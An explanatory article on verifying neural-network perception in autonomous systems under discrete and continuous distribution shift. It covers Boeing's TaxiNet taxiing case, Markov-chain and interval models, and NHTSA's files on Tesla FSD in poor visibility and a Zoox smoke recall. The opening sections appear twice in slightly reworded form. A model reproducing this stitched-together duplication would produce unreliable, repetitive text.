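# Verifying Learned Perception Under Discrete and Continuous Distribution Shift

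## How learned perception is verified and what counts as a shift

Autonomous aircraft, cars and robots steer using an estimate of their own position and surroundings. In many of them, a neural network computes that estimate from camera images or laser scans. This is called learned perception because engineers train the network on a large set of labelled examples instead of writing rules for turning pixels into a position. Formal verification means trying to prove, from a mathematical model of a system, that the system has a stated property, such as never leaving the road. Chip designers use it routinely, but learned perception is harder to verify because a proof needs an exact description of the network's possible inputs, and those inputs depend on how the outside world looks.

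A distribution shift is a difference between the data engineers used to build or test a perception model and the data the model meets in use. Neural networks tend to make more mistakes under such a shift. A shift can be discrete, meaning a switch between a few known conditions such as daylight and floodlight, or continuous, as when fog thickens. Which kind it is affects what anyone can prove about the model.

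### The closed loop

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes a useful example, Boeing's experimental system for guiding an aircraft along the centreline of a taxiway by camera. A neural network called TaxiNet takes an image of the taxiway and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres and the angle between its heading and the centreline in degrees. A controller uses these estimates to steer. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the centreline's direction.

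Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, split a system of this kind into four parts. Write s for the aircraft's true state (its real distance and angle) and e for the environment condition, meaning everything outside that state that affects the picture. One turn of the loop is then:

- Sensor: r ~ ρ_e(s). The camera produces an image r, drawn at random from a distribution that depends on s and e.
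- Perception network: y = p(r). The network turns the image into an estimate y.
- Controller: u = g(y). The estimate determines a steering command u.
- Dynamics: s′ = f(s, u). The aircraft moves to a new state s′, and the cycle starts again.

The sensor is modelled as a distribution over images because the same position can produce many different ones. An aircraft one metre left of the line may be under cloud or in sun, on wet tarmac or dry, and the camera adds noise. The loop therefore behaves randomly even if the network, the controller and the dynamics are all deterministic. The loop is *closed* because a wrong estimate moves the aircraft, which changes where the camera takes its next image.

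### Why nobody can specify "all images of a taxiway"

A proof about TaxiNet would naturally cover every image of a taxiway, but there is no known formula for separating those images from the network's other possible inputs. Each input is a colour picture of 360 by 200 pixels, represented by 216,000 whole numbers between 0 and 255. There are about 10^520,000 possible inputs, and nearly all of them are meaningless noise.

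Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, write the problem as a formula with two blanks, which in the notation above is ∀r ∈ ?, Φ?(p(r)). The blanks are the set of images and the property Φ that the output should satisfy. Checking whether an estimate is correct requires the aircraft's true position, which is not supplied with the pixels. A procedure that recovered the position from any image without error would fill the second blank, but it would also be a perfect perception system, and there would be nothing left to verify.

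Much of the work on verifying neural networks therefore proves a narrower property called local robustness, which means that the output for one labelled image stays the same when every pixel changes by no more than some small amount. This property is exact, but it applies only to a single image and doesn't cover shifts such as fog, which changes pixels by larger amounts.

Models trained on both images and text make it partly possible to write specifications in human terms. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) defines a language in which a developer can require, for example, that an image containing metal and wheels but no ears be classified as a truck or a car. In *Fighting AI with AI*, Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2025) propose a similar way to monitor a small NASA rover. The statement "the rover is on the path" counts as true of an image when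 a vision-language model's similarity score between the image and a matching caption exceeds 0.4. This narrows the gap between English requirements and raw pixels, but I don't think it closes the gap.

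## How learned perception is verified and what counts as a shift

Autonomous aircraft, cars and robots steer using an estimate of their own position and surroundings. In many of them, a neural network computes this estimate from camera images or laser scans. This is called learned perception because engineers fit the network to a large set of labelled examples instead of writing rules for turning pixels into a position. Formal verification is the attempt to prove, from a mathematical model of a system, that the system has a stated property, such as never leaving the road. Chip designers use it routinely, but it is harder to apply to learned perception because a proof needs an exact account of the network's possible inputs, which depend on the appearance of the outside world.

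A distribution shift is a difference between the data engineers used to build or test a perception model and the data the model receives in use. Networks tend to make more mistakes under such a shift. Some shifts are discrete, meaning that conditions switch between a few known cases, such as daylight and floodlight. Others are continuous, as when fog thickens. The type of shift affects what anyone can prove about the model.

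### The closed loop

Boeing's experimental taxiing system, for example, uses a camera to guide an aircraft along the centreline of a taxiway. Its neural network, TaxiNet, takes in a picture of the taxiway and returns the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres and the angle between its heading and the centreline in degrees (Păsăreanu, Mangal et al., 2023, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*). A controller uses these values to steer. The aircraft must always stay within 8 metres of the centreline and keep its heading within 35 degrees of it.

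Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, split a system of this kind into four parts. Write s for the aircraft's true state (its real distance and angle) and e for the environment condition, meaning everything outside that state that affects the picture. One turn of the loop is then:

- Sensor: r ~ ρ_e(s). The camera produces an image r, drawn at random from a distribution that depends on s and e.
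- Perception network: y = p(r). The network turns the image into an estimate y.
- Controller: u = g(y). The estimate determines a steering command u.
- Dynamics: s′ = f(s, u). The aircraft moves to a new state s′, and the cycle starts again.

The sensor model has to be a distribution because the camera can produce many different images from the same position. An aircraft one metre left of the line may be under cloud or in sun, on wet tarmac or dry, and the camera adds noise. The loop as a whole therefore behaves randomly even if the network, the controller and the dynamics are all deterministic. The loop is closed because a wrong estimate changes where the aircraft goes, and the camera takes the next image from there.

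### Why nobody can specify "all images of a taxiway"

A proof about TaxiNet would naturally cover every image of a taxiway, but there is no known formula for distinguishing those images from the other possible inputs. Each input is a colour picture of 360 by 200 pixels, represented as 216,000 whole numbers between 0 and 255. There are about 10^520,000 possible inputs, and nearly all of them are meaningless noise.

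In *CAMUS*, Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) write the difficulty as a formula with two blanks. In the notation above, it is ∀r ∈ ?, Φ?(p(r)). The blanks are the set of images and the property Φ that the output should satisfy. To judge whether an estimate is correct, one must know the aircraft's true position, which does not come with the image. A procedure that recovered the position from any image without error would fill the second blank, but it would also be a perfect perception system, making verification unnecessary.

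Much of the work on verifying neural networks therefore proves a narrower property called local robustness, which means that the output for one labelled image stays the same when the pixels change by no more than some small amount. This property is exact, but it covers only small changes to a single image, and thick fog changes the pixels by much more than that.

Vision-language models, which are trained on images and text together, offer a partial way to write specifications in human terms. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) defines a language in which a developer can require a classifier to answer "truck" or "car" whenever an image contains metal and wheels but no ears. In *Fighting AI with AI*, Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2025) propose a similar method for monitoring an experimental NASA rover, in which "the rover is on the path" counts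 as true of an image when a vision-language model gives the image and a matching caption a similarity score above 0.4. This narrows the gap between English requirements and raw pixels but doesn't close it, because the check relies on a second neural network that has no specification either.

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) advise engineers to specify the behaviour of the whole system rather than that of the learned component. A property such as "stay within 8 metres of the line" is easy to write down because it doesn't refer to pixels. However, the model must still include the sensor and the network in some form.

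### Three ways to put perception into a model

Watson and colleagues group the existing methods by whether they model the sensor, assume a bound on perception error, or measure how often the network produces each output.

Modelling the sensor means writing or training an image generator G, a formula or neural network that produces the image expected for a given state s and physical conditions θ. The statement to prove is then that Φ(s, p(G(s, θ))) holds for every s and every θ in the chosen ranges. This specifies both the images, which are those G can produce, and the true state, which is an input to G. Girard-Satabin and colleagues proposed using driving simulators as the generator. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, instead train a small network, because they say a camera exposed to changing light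 and weather has "no closed-form description". The result applies to the real aircraft only as far as the generator is faithful to the real camera. The proof is also computationally demanding because the verifier has to analyse the layers of the perception network itself, which Watson and colleagues note generally works only for networks of modest size.

A perception contract is a bound on perception error that is sufficient to prove the whole system safe. In its simplest form, it is |y − s| ≤ c for some constant c. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes two tasks. The first is to prove that the aircraft stays on the taxiway as long as every estimate satisfies the bound. This proof involves neither images nor neural perception, so established control theory applies. The second is to check, on images with known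 positions, that the network satisfies the bound. The bound can vary with position, since a controller may tolerate a large error near the line but very little near the edge. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) automates part of this process by working backwards from the safety property to the weakest condition on the network's outputs that guarantees it.

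The check against data is the weak point. Mitra and colleagues point out that tools for verifying networks cannot prove a contract, because it relates the estimate to the true position behind the image, and that position is not part of the network's input. The method also does not quantify the danger if the network occasionally breaks the contract.

Such a figure is what the third group of methods supplies. Engineers photograph the taxiway from known positions, run the network on the pictures and count. If C_e(s, y) is the number of images from state s under condition e for which the network returned y, then

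α_e(s)(y) = C_e(s, y) / Σ_y′ C_e(s, y′)

estimates the probability of output y in state s. The table α_e is a perception abstraction, and it replaces the camera and the network together. Its size depends on the number of states and outputs and not on the number of parameters in the network, which may run to billions. The states and outputs do have to be finite in number, so engineers cut distance and angle into bands.

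Suppose, to take invented numbers, that there are only two states, "on the line" and "off the line". From on the line the network returns "on" for 900 images in 1,000 and "off" for 100. From off the line it returns "off" for 600 and "on" for 400. The controller goes straight after an "on" and turns after an "off", and a turn always takes the aircraft from one state to the other. Now the probability of each next state depends only on the present state:

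| | to on | to off |
|---|---|---|
| from on | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| from off | 0.6 | 0.4 |

This is a Markov chain, a set of states with a table P of transition probabilities in which every row sums to 1. In general, P_e(s, s′) is the sum of α_e(s)(y) over all outputs y for which f(s, g(y)) = s′. An aircraft that starts on the line is off it after two steps with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.13. Probabilistic model checkers are programs that do the same arithmetic for much larger chains.

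### What a guarantee covers

Verification with contracts or image generators usually guarantees a property for every input in a set, so a single counterexample refutes the guarantee. For example, the property might be that the aircraft stays on the taxiway from every starting position and under every condition in the range. Verification with a perception abstraction gives a guarantee with a stated probability of failure, such as that at most 1 taxi run in 100 ends off the taxiway.

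The probabilities in the abstraction come from a finite number of images, however, and may be wrong. A network that errs on 3% of images would still get through 100 independent ones without a mistake about one time in twenty (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). A clean record on 100 images thus rules out error rates above roughly 3%, at 95% confidence, and nothing finer. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, keep the two sorts of uncertainty apart by nesting one probability inside another:

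Pr_data [ Pr_run (the run is safe) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability is over runs of the aircraft, and the outer one is over datasets. With β = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the method would yield a correct claim of 99% safety for at least 95% of the datasets that engineers could have collected. This does not mean that 95% of runs are safe, or guarantee that the claim is correct for the particular dataset they used.

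Engineers can carry statistical confidence through a proof by replacing each transition probability with a range, which gives an interval Markov model. In the two-state example, let the probability of going from on to off lie between 0.05 and 0.15, and that of staying off between 0.3 and 0.5. The other two ranges follow because the probabilities leaving a state must add up to 1 (*Parametric Verification*, 2019). The chance of being off the line after two steps then lies between 0.0625 and 0.2025, compared with the earlier single value of 0.13. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) presents the general theory as a game in which an adversary called nature picks the worst values the ranges allow. A bound that holds for those values also holds for the true ones, provided they lie inside the ranges.

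Any of these guarantees may concern the network alone (an open-loop claim) or the whole cycle of sensing and motion (a closed-loop claim). The same open-loop error rate can lead to very different closed-loop results. The network in the example misjudges an aircraft on the line 10% of the time. If the aircraft can recover as in the table, it spends about 14% of its time off the line in the long run. If the edge of the line were instead a ditch with no way out, the same network would put the aircraft in it within ten steps with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Judging safety therefore requires knowing the controller and the dynamics as well as the network's accuracy.

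Even a closed-loop proof is about a model. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) distinguish an abstract guarantee, which concerns a model and the data behind it, from an operational guarantee, which concerns a physical machine in its real environment. Getting from the first to the second requires assumptions such as "no distribution shift", which means that observations at run time follow the same distribution as the data used at design time. In 104 papers on control, verification and run-time assurance, they found that authors rarely state their assumptions about neural components explicitly. In *Closed-loop Analysis*, by contrast, Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the distribution of images is fixed and leave relaxing this assumption to future research.

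### Discrete and continuous shift

Engineers can relax that assumption by naming the conditions in advance. A discrete shift is a change from one condition to another within a finite set E of environment conditions, each with its own data. For E = {bright, dark}, engineers collect two sets of images, compute two abstractions and obtain two Markov chains, P_bright and P_dark, which a model checker can analyse in turn. Separate tables are useful because TaxiNet estimates heading far less accurately in dark images than in bright ones, so a pooled table would not describe either condition accurately. The method requires an expert who can list the conditions and enough images for every state under each.

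A continuous shift is a change in a shift parameter θ, which consists of one or more real-valued quantities and ranges over a region Θ. If only brightness varies, Θ might be the interval from 0 to 1. If fog density varies too, Θ might be a rectangle. The sensor, abstraction and chain all depend on θ and are written ρ_θ, α_θ and P_θ, so there are infinitely many chains, and most have no dataset. Tests at brightness 0.2 and 0.8 give no guarantee at 0.5 unless there is a limit on how fast the network's outputs can change between those values.

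An interval Markov model can replace the whole family if each transition's range covers every value it takes as θ moves through Θ. The interval model may be pessimistic because it lets each transition vary separately, whereas a single θ fixes them all. For example, if raising θ from 0 to 1 steadily increases the on-to-off probability from 0.05 to 0.15 and decreases the probability of staying off from 0.5 to 0.3, the two worst values never occur together. The true maximum chance of being off the line after two steps is 0.1725, but the interval model allows 0.2025.

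The total variation distance measures how far apart two conditions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that their distributions give to the same event, and for a finite list of outcomes it equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Suppose that, for an aircraft on the line, the network outputs "on" and "off" with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 in bright light, and 0.7 and 0.3 in the dark. The distance between the two output distributions is then ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. If no bright photograph matches a dark one pixel for pixel, the distance between the two *image* distributions is 1, the maximum, however well the network performs. Only the distance between the *output* distributions reflects the change in what the controller receives.

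Whether the shift θ is continuous does not depend on whether the vehicle state s is continuous. Peper and colleagues divide a continuous state into bins because current tools struggle with Markov models on continuous spaces, but this affects only s. A model may have twenty bands of distance from the line and a brightness that takes any value between 0 and 1, or an exact real-valued distance and only two lighting levels.

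How conditions change over time is a separate modelling choice from whether their values are discrete or continuous. A real-valued brightness can drop instantly when the aircraft rolls into the shadow of a terminal, and a lamp with two settings may stay on one all night. Watson and colleagues hold a condition fixed for a set number of steps and then allow a switch to another. Akinwande and colleagues let their physical quantities take any value in the range at every step, regardless of the previous value, so their model allows a jump from the darkest setting to the brightest between two frames.

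The same choice arises in interval models. *Satisfiability Bounds for ω-regular Properties in Interval-valued Markov Chains* (2018) distinguishes between probabilities that are fixed at the start and probabilities that may change at each step. In the two-state example, the chance that the aircraft stays on the line for one step and leaves it at the next is at most 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275 if the probabilities are fixed, but can reach 0.95 × 0.15 = 0.1425 if they may change between steps. A proof that allows sudden changes therefore also covers steady conditions, though it may fail for an aircraft that would be safe in any slowly changing light.

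## Glare, fog and smoke: shifts met by cars on public roads

Cars on public roads already meet continuous shifts such as glare, fog, dust and smoke. Two files of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, record what happened when these conditions impaired a car's view of the road. The first concerns Tesla's driver assistance system, and the second a fleet of driverless taxis, which led to a recall within a month.

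### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is an optional system that steers, accelerates and brakes a Tesla under the driver's supervision, using only cameras to detect what is on the road ahead. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into FSD on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in which a car using the system had entered an area of poor visibility. One of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) gives sun glare, fog and airborne dust as examples of what caused the poor visibility.

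On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. By then it had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first stage, reports that in the crashes investigators had reviewed, FSD did not detect the impaired visibility or alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

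The alleged defect is in the degradation detection system, the software that should detect when the cameras are no longer good enough and warn the driver. Tesla introduced it in mid-2021, when the company began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. Tesla started work on an update on 28 June 2024, one day after reporting to the agency a fatal crash from November 2023. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. NHTSA (2026), in a second summary of the same title, also raises doubts about the updated software and lists six more recent incidents to analyse. At that point the agency did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

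Nobody can work out a crash rate from these numbers, because neither summary includes the distance that the roughly 3.2 million vehicles in the inquiry drove on FSD in fog or glare. The agency has since asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and model, but those figures still would not separate clear days from foggy ones. The count of nine may also be too low, because Tesla said limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying such crashes consistently.

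Tesla's defence is partly that the driver remains responsible. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, cites small print on the company's website stating that FSD needs active supervision and does "not make the vehicle autonomous". Tesla has also told regulators and courts that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times, according to a report on a separate inquiry into traffic violations that was carried by FIPA, a Canadian privacy association. NHTSA is concerned that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that they needed to intervene.

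Tesla also said on an earnings call in April 2025 that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The Star's *US agency deepens probe into Tesla self-driving technology* (2026) reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, stands by cameras as the only sensors. Some of the company's public statements claim much more than its small print does. The agency's letter includes a post by Musk that FSD "can operate in all conditions" and one by Tesla that it "can drive in whiteout conditions".

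Outsiders can check little of this. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first answers secret permanently, arguing that competitors would profit from them. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) covers a presentation on photon counting. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that no public version of another Tesla response is available.

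The inquiry still appeared to be open in early December 2026, with no recall or closure announced. Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of the 24 questions to 23 September.

### A yes-or-no alert for a continuous quantity

Two of the questions that kept the August deadline are close to what a verifier would ask. In one, NHTSA asks for the greatest distance at which FSD can detect an object, and the greatest at which it can classify one, in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Where a condition varies in severity, Tesla must give the physical parameters its figures apply to, such as visibility range or fog density. In the other, NHTSA asks how long the software takes to recognise an obscured area after the area first comes into view, how long the software then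 takes to decide whether to stay engaged, and how long the driver waits for an alert.

In the earlier notation, fog density is a shift parameter θ, and the agency is asking for detection distance as a function of θ. But the software has to reduce this continuous quantity to a yes-or-no decision at each moment about whether to alert the driver.

A rough calculation shows why no single fog density is the right place for the threshold. Suppose that a driver needs 2 seconds to take over and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. A car travelling at v metres per second needs

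2v + v²/12

metres to stop. That is about 73 metres at 20 m/s (45 mph) and 135 metres at 30 m/s (67 mph). Fog in which the cameras can detect a stationary car at 100 metres is tolerable at the lower speed and dangerous at the higher one. If the driver at 30 m/s learns of the obstacle at 100 metres, the car covers 60 of them before the brakes act and hits the obstacle at about 20 m/s. Delay in the software has much the same effect as thicker fog, because each extra second uses up another 30 metres. The calculation also takes the fog density as known, whereas a real car has to estimate θ while driving, from the same impaired images.

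False alarms limit how sensitive an engineer can make the alert. If 100 of every 100,000 minutes of driving have dangerously poor visibility, a detector that catches 95% of those minutes and wrongly flags 1% of the others produces 95 correct alerts and 999 false ones. Drivers soon ignore a warning that is usually false, and a car that brakes for no reason creates a new danger. Raising the threshold removes many of the false alerts, but it also delays the real one when fog is thickening.

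Several of the agency's questions are about this trade-off. It asks what confidence value triggers each alert, how many true and false detections the software made, and what Tesla gave up when it reduced false braking. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime.

The letter defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the vehicle cannot clear and that keep the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Ordinary rain and darkness may not count, because wipers and headlights can deal with them. The definition is reasonable for investigating crashes, but it would be circular in a proof because the conditions to be covered would depend on where the software fails. A verifier would need the region Θ in physical units, for example every visibility from 50 to 500 metres.

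### The Zoox smoke recall

Zoox's taxis have no driver to alert, so the software has to respond to poor visibility by itself. On 20 June 2026, an unoccupied Zoox taxi came upon heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene, where firefighters had not yet put out cones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which Zoox submitted, the vehicle entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed out, guided by a remote operator.

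Zoox told the agency about the event on 25 June. Its safety committee decided on a recall on 7 July, and by 15 July the company had released new software to every affected vehicle in use on public roads. The recall covered 105 vehicles. Zoox identified no injuries and found no similar events in its records. The report gives the share of vehicles with the defect as 100%, since they all ran the affected software. When cars run the same software, a shift that causes one to fail is likely to cause any other that encounters it to fail too.

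The report describes the remedy as a software update that better detects and responds to heavy smoke. It doesn't state how dense the smoke was or what density the new software can handle. A single event could not show which densities the software can handle, because it may cope with smoke like that of 20 June and still fail in thinner smoke that hides less of the scene but looks more like ordinary haze.

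Neither file describes its case as distribution shift. Calling it that is an interpretation, and the cause could instead be a limit of the sensor. Dust can hide the car ahead so completely that the image contains no trace of it, and then no number of dusty training images would help. Such a failure could occur even if the training data matched the road perfectly. Establishing a shift would require evidence that these conditions were rarer, or looked different, in the training data than on the road. The agency has asked for part of that evidence, the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the training, validation and test sets of two parts of Tesla's warning software.

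The two explanations call for different fixes, since more data might correct for a shift, while a blinded camera may need a second kind of sensor. In both cases, the probabilities of the network's outputs change with the density of the fog or smoke, so a verifier can no longer rely on a table of probabilities measured in clear air.

### Other sources of shift

Weather is one of several things that can separate the data a network was built on from the data it meets:

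| Source of shift | Example | Natural form |
|---|---|---|
| Light and weather | Fog thickens along a motorway | Mostly continuous |
| Sensor wear or replacement | Grit scratches a lens; a garage fits a different camera | Wear is continuous, replacement discrete |
| New places | A taxi service opens in another city | Mixed |
| Unfamiliar objects | A burning flare lies in the lane | Discrete, but with no complete list |
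| Simulation to reality | A network trained on rendered images receives real ones | Discrete |
| Controller visiting different states | New steering software runs closer to the kerb | Mixed |

Many of the conditions that engineers treat as discrete are continuous. For example, *SHIFT* (Sun, Segu and colleagues, 2022) provides a large set of simulated driving scenes, each with a numerical setting, such as the sun's altitude in degrees, and a named label, such as "night", that covers an interval of those settings. A test on "night" therefore covers the whole interval only if its images are spread across it. Some changes in lighting are discrete, though, such as the lamps in a tunnel switching on.

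Sensors change both suddenly and gradually. Tesla made a discrete change when it moved its cars away from radar in 2021, and dirt may build up on the lenses of the same cars over months. SHIFT also varies the camera's direction, which is continuous because a knock can turn a mounting by any angle.

Place names form a finite list but explain little of the variation between scenes. SHIFT separates urban, village and rural scenes, yet two streets in one city may look less alike than two streets in different cities. Road width and building height vary continuously, while road sign designs change discretely from country to country. An engineer who collects data city by city has a finite set of conditions E, but scenes within each condition still vary a great deal.

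Unfamiliar objects cause a different difficulty. A flare is either in the road or it isn't, so there is no continuum to cover, but nobody can list every object that might appear. Even ordinary objects can cause failures. *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (Shepardson, 2026) quotes a letter in which the head of NHTSA told developers that robotaxis had failed to recognise "flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire, and traffic cones". The Zoox incident combined both difficulties, since the smoke could have had any density and the software handled that kind of fire scene badly.

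The shift from simulation to reality is easier to study because developers can often get data from both. Sun and colleagues compared their simulated scenes with BDD100K, a collection of real driving images. Networks lost accuracy in similar ways on both datasets, and the methods that did better on one also did better on the other. This supports using a simulator to compare networks. It gives less support for using an error probability from the simulator in a proof about a real car, because the proof depends on the actual value.

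### When the controller causes the shift

The data can shift even when the outside world stays the same, because the controller determines where the vehicle goes and therefore what its camera records. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, distinguish this control-based shift, which changes how often the vehicle is in each state, from deployment shift, which changes the probabilities of the network's outputs within a state.

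The invented aircraft of the previous section shows the difference. Its network is wrong about 10% of images taken on the line and 40% of those taken off it. With the original controller the aircraft spends one seventh of its time off the line, so the overall error rate is

6/7 × 0.1 + 1/7 × 0.4 ≈ 14%.

A worse controller that leaves the aircraft off the line half the time raises the overall error rate to 25%. The network is no worse in either state, so the perception abstraction, which has a separate row for each state, is still correct. An engineer only has to recompute the Markov chain with the new controller. But if darkness raises the error on the line from 10% to 30%, the abstraction's row for that state is wrong, and only new data or an assumption about how darkness affects the network can correct it.

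This is a good reason to measure errors state by state instead of quoting one accuracy figure. The protection is weaker when a "state" is a band of positions. If one band runs from 0 to 2 metres from the line, and the network errs more towards the outer edge, a controller that keeps the aircraft at 1.9 metres changes the band's error rate. In the model, the control-based shift then becomes a deployment shift. Narrower bands reduce the effect, but each needs its own images.

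Scarbro and Mangal use "deployment shift" broadly, to include the sampling error from estimating each probability with a limited number of images. Their method, which blocks unsafe actions while the vehicle is running, gives each probability an interval, much like the interval Markov models described earlier. More images narrow the intervals, which helps if conditions stay the same. But there is no particular reason to expect an interval computed from clear-weather images to contain the error rate in fog, and narrowing it with more clear-weather images makes it less likely to do so.

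### How much accuracy a network loses

In the SHIFT experiments, Sun and colleagues measured how much such changes affect several perception tasks. They trained networks only on clear daytime scenes, then tested them in other conditions. The table gives their results for labelling every pixel by type, finding objects, and estimating distance. The first two scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better; the third is an error, so lower is better.

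| Test condition | Pixel labelling | Object detection | Distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 83.6 | 46.9 | 9.6 |
| Partly cloudy | 79.3 | 47.4 | 10.0 |
| Overcast | 79.4 | 41.1 | 8.9 |
| Fog | 62.4 | 21.0 | 12.0 |
| Rain | 54.6 | 41.3 | 10.3 |
| Dawn or dusk | 60.8 | 37.3 | 19.7 |
| Night | 42.8 | 15.4 | 27.9 |

The networks date from 2022 or earlier, so their scores don't indicate how accurate a car on sale now is. The differences between conditions are more useful. Fog more than halves the object detection score while rain lowers it by only a few points, but for pixel labelling rain is worse than fog. Engineers therefore can't use a single ranking of conditions by severity for every network. Some changes even help slightly, as overcast skies do for distance estimation. A verifier who tests only the two ends of a range is assuming that the error rises steadily between them, and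 these results give little reason to expect that.

The table also has only one row for fog. SHIFT records finer degrees of severity, but Sun and colleagues grouped them to match the labels in BDD100K. The overall score of 21.0 therefore covers a range of densities and does not bound the loss in the thickest fog.

They also tested whether a network's confidence still predicts its errors. They measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so a network that is 90% confident and right 60% of the time has a gap of 30 points. For pixel labelling on simulated scenes, the gap grew from 3.3 points on clear days to 48.8 in fog and 64.7 at night. On the real images of BDD100K, it grew from 9.6 on clear days to 48.6 at night but was almost unchanged in fog, at 9.7. The real images therefore support the result for night but not for fog. The night result is still a concern for any alert that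 depends on a confidence threshold, because the confidence value may become unreliable in the conditions that should trigger the alert.

Sun and colleagues also made 600 sequences in which conditions change gradually, for example from day to night, and then return to where they began. They used these mainly to test adaptation methods, which adjust a trained network to new conditions without new labels. In separate tests on stepwise changes, adapting directly to night raised the pixel labelling score from 42.8 to 45.3, and adapting through intermediate conditions raised it to 47.3. In fog, the same two methods lowered the score from 62.4 to 59.1 and 57.3, respectively.

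A third method adjusts the network after every frame of the drive. It improved accuracy in the new conditions, but the network became worse in clear daylight and did not recover when daylight returned. The best rate of adjustment also depended on how fast conditions changed. Such a method also makes verification harder, because the function p that turns images into estimates changes with every frame. A table of error probabilities measured before the drive therefore no longer describes the network the car is using.

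## Aircraft taxiing in bright and dark conditions: verification over a finite set of shifts

Boeing's taxiing system is easier to analyse than a car in fog because researchers have treated its lighting as either bright or dark and kept its network fixed. Watson and colleagues calculated how likely the aircraft is to go wrong in bright light, in the dark, and when the light changes partway along the taxiway. They built on the 2023 case study by Păsăreanu and colleagues, which used one perception abstraction for all lighting conditions.

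### One table for all lighting

Both studies divide the aircraft's position into five bands. The centre band extends 1.6 metres to each side of the centreline. Each side has two more bands, from 1.6 to 4.8 metres and from 4.8 to 8 metres. Headings fall into three bands: straight (within about 11.7 degrees of the centreline's direction), left and right. Combining the position and heading bands gives 15 states. A sixteenth, the error state, represents an aircraft that has exceeded the 8-metre or 35-degree limit, and the model has no transitions out of it.

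Boeing supplied 11,108 images with known positions and headings. The 2023 study ran TaxiNet on all of them and counted its answers. These are the counts for heading:

| True heading | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 | 91 | 0 | 95.7% |
| Straight | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 | 67.5% |
| Right | 211 | 744 | 1,017 | 51.6% |

Each probability in the abstraction is a count divided by its row total, as in the earlier formula for α_e but with a single condition e. For example, the network classifies a straight heading as left with probability 2,139/7,035 = 0.304. In a similar table for position, the network's overall accuracy is 62.4%. When the aircraft is in the centre band, the network outputs "centre" with probability 0.842, "right" with probability 0.148 and "left" with probability 0.010.

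The controller steers the aircraft back towards the line, or straight on if it already seems to be returning. With these tables, we can work out one step of the Markov chain by hand. An aircraft that is centred and straight should continue straight on. The 2023 model treats errors in position and heading as independent, so both estimates are correct with probability 0.842 × 0.675 = 0.568. The controller also commands "straight on" when the two errors cancel out, as when the network places the aircraft right of the line and pointing left. Such pairs of errors add another 0.045. The aircraft thus goes straight on with probability 0.61, turns left with probability 0.12 and turns right with probability 0.27.

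In this simple model of the aircraft's motion, an unnecessary right turn moves a centred aircraft into the next band, pointing right. A second right turn takes its heading past the limit, which puts it in the error state. The first turn has a probability of about 0.27 and the second 0.037, so the aircraft reaches the error state within two steps with a probability of about 0.27 × 0.037, or 1%. The model checker PRISM does the same calculation for longer runs, and took less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps.

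Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a guard that rejects an image when values inside the network match patterns associated with large errors. The guard accepted 82.1% of the images, and heading accuracy on those was 76%, compared with 70% on the full set. After a rejection the camera takes another picture, and after ten rejections in a row the system aborts. The guard lowered the calculated probability of error, and in the model the probability of an abort is only 0.179^10, or about 3 in 100 million, for each reading. But this figure assumes that each new picture has the same independent chance of rejection, and if the guard rejects a picture because the taxiway is dark, it will probably reject the next one too.

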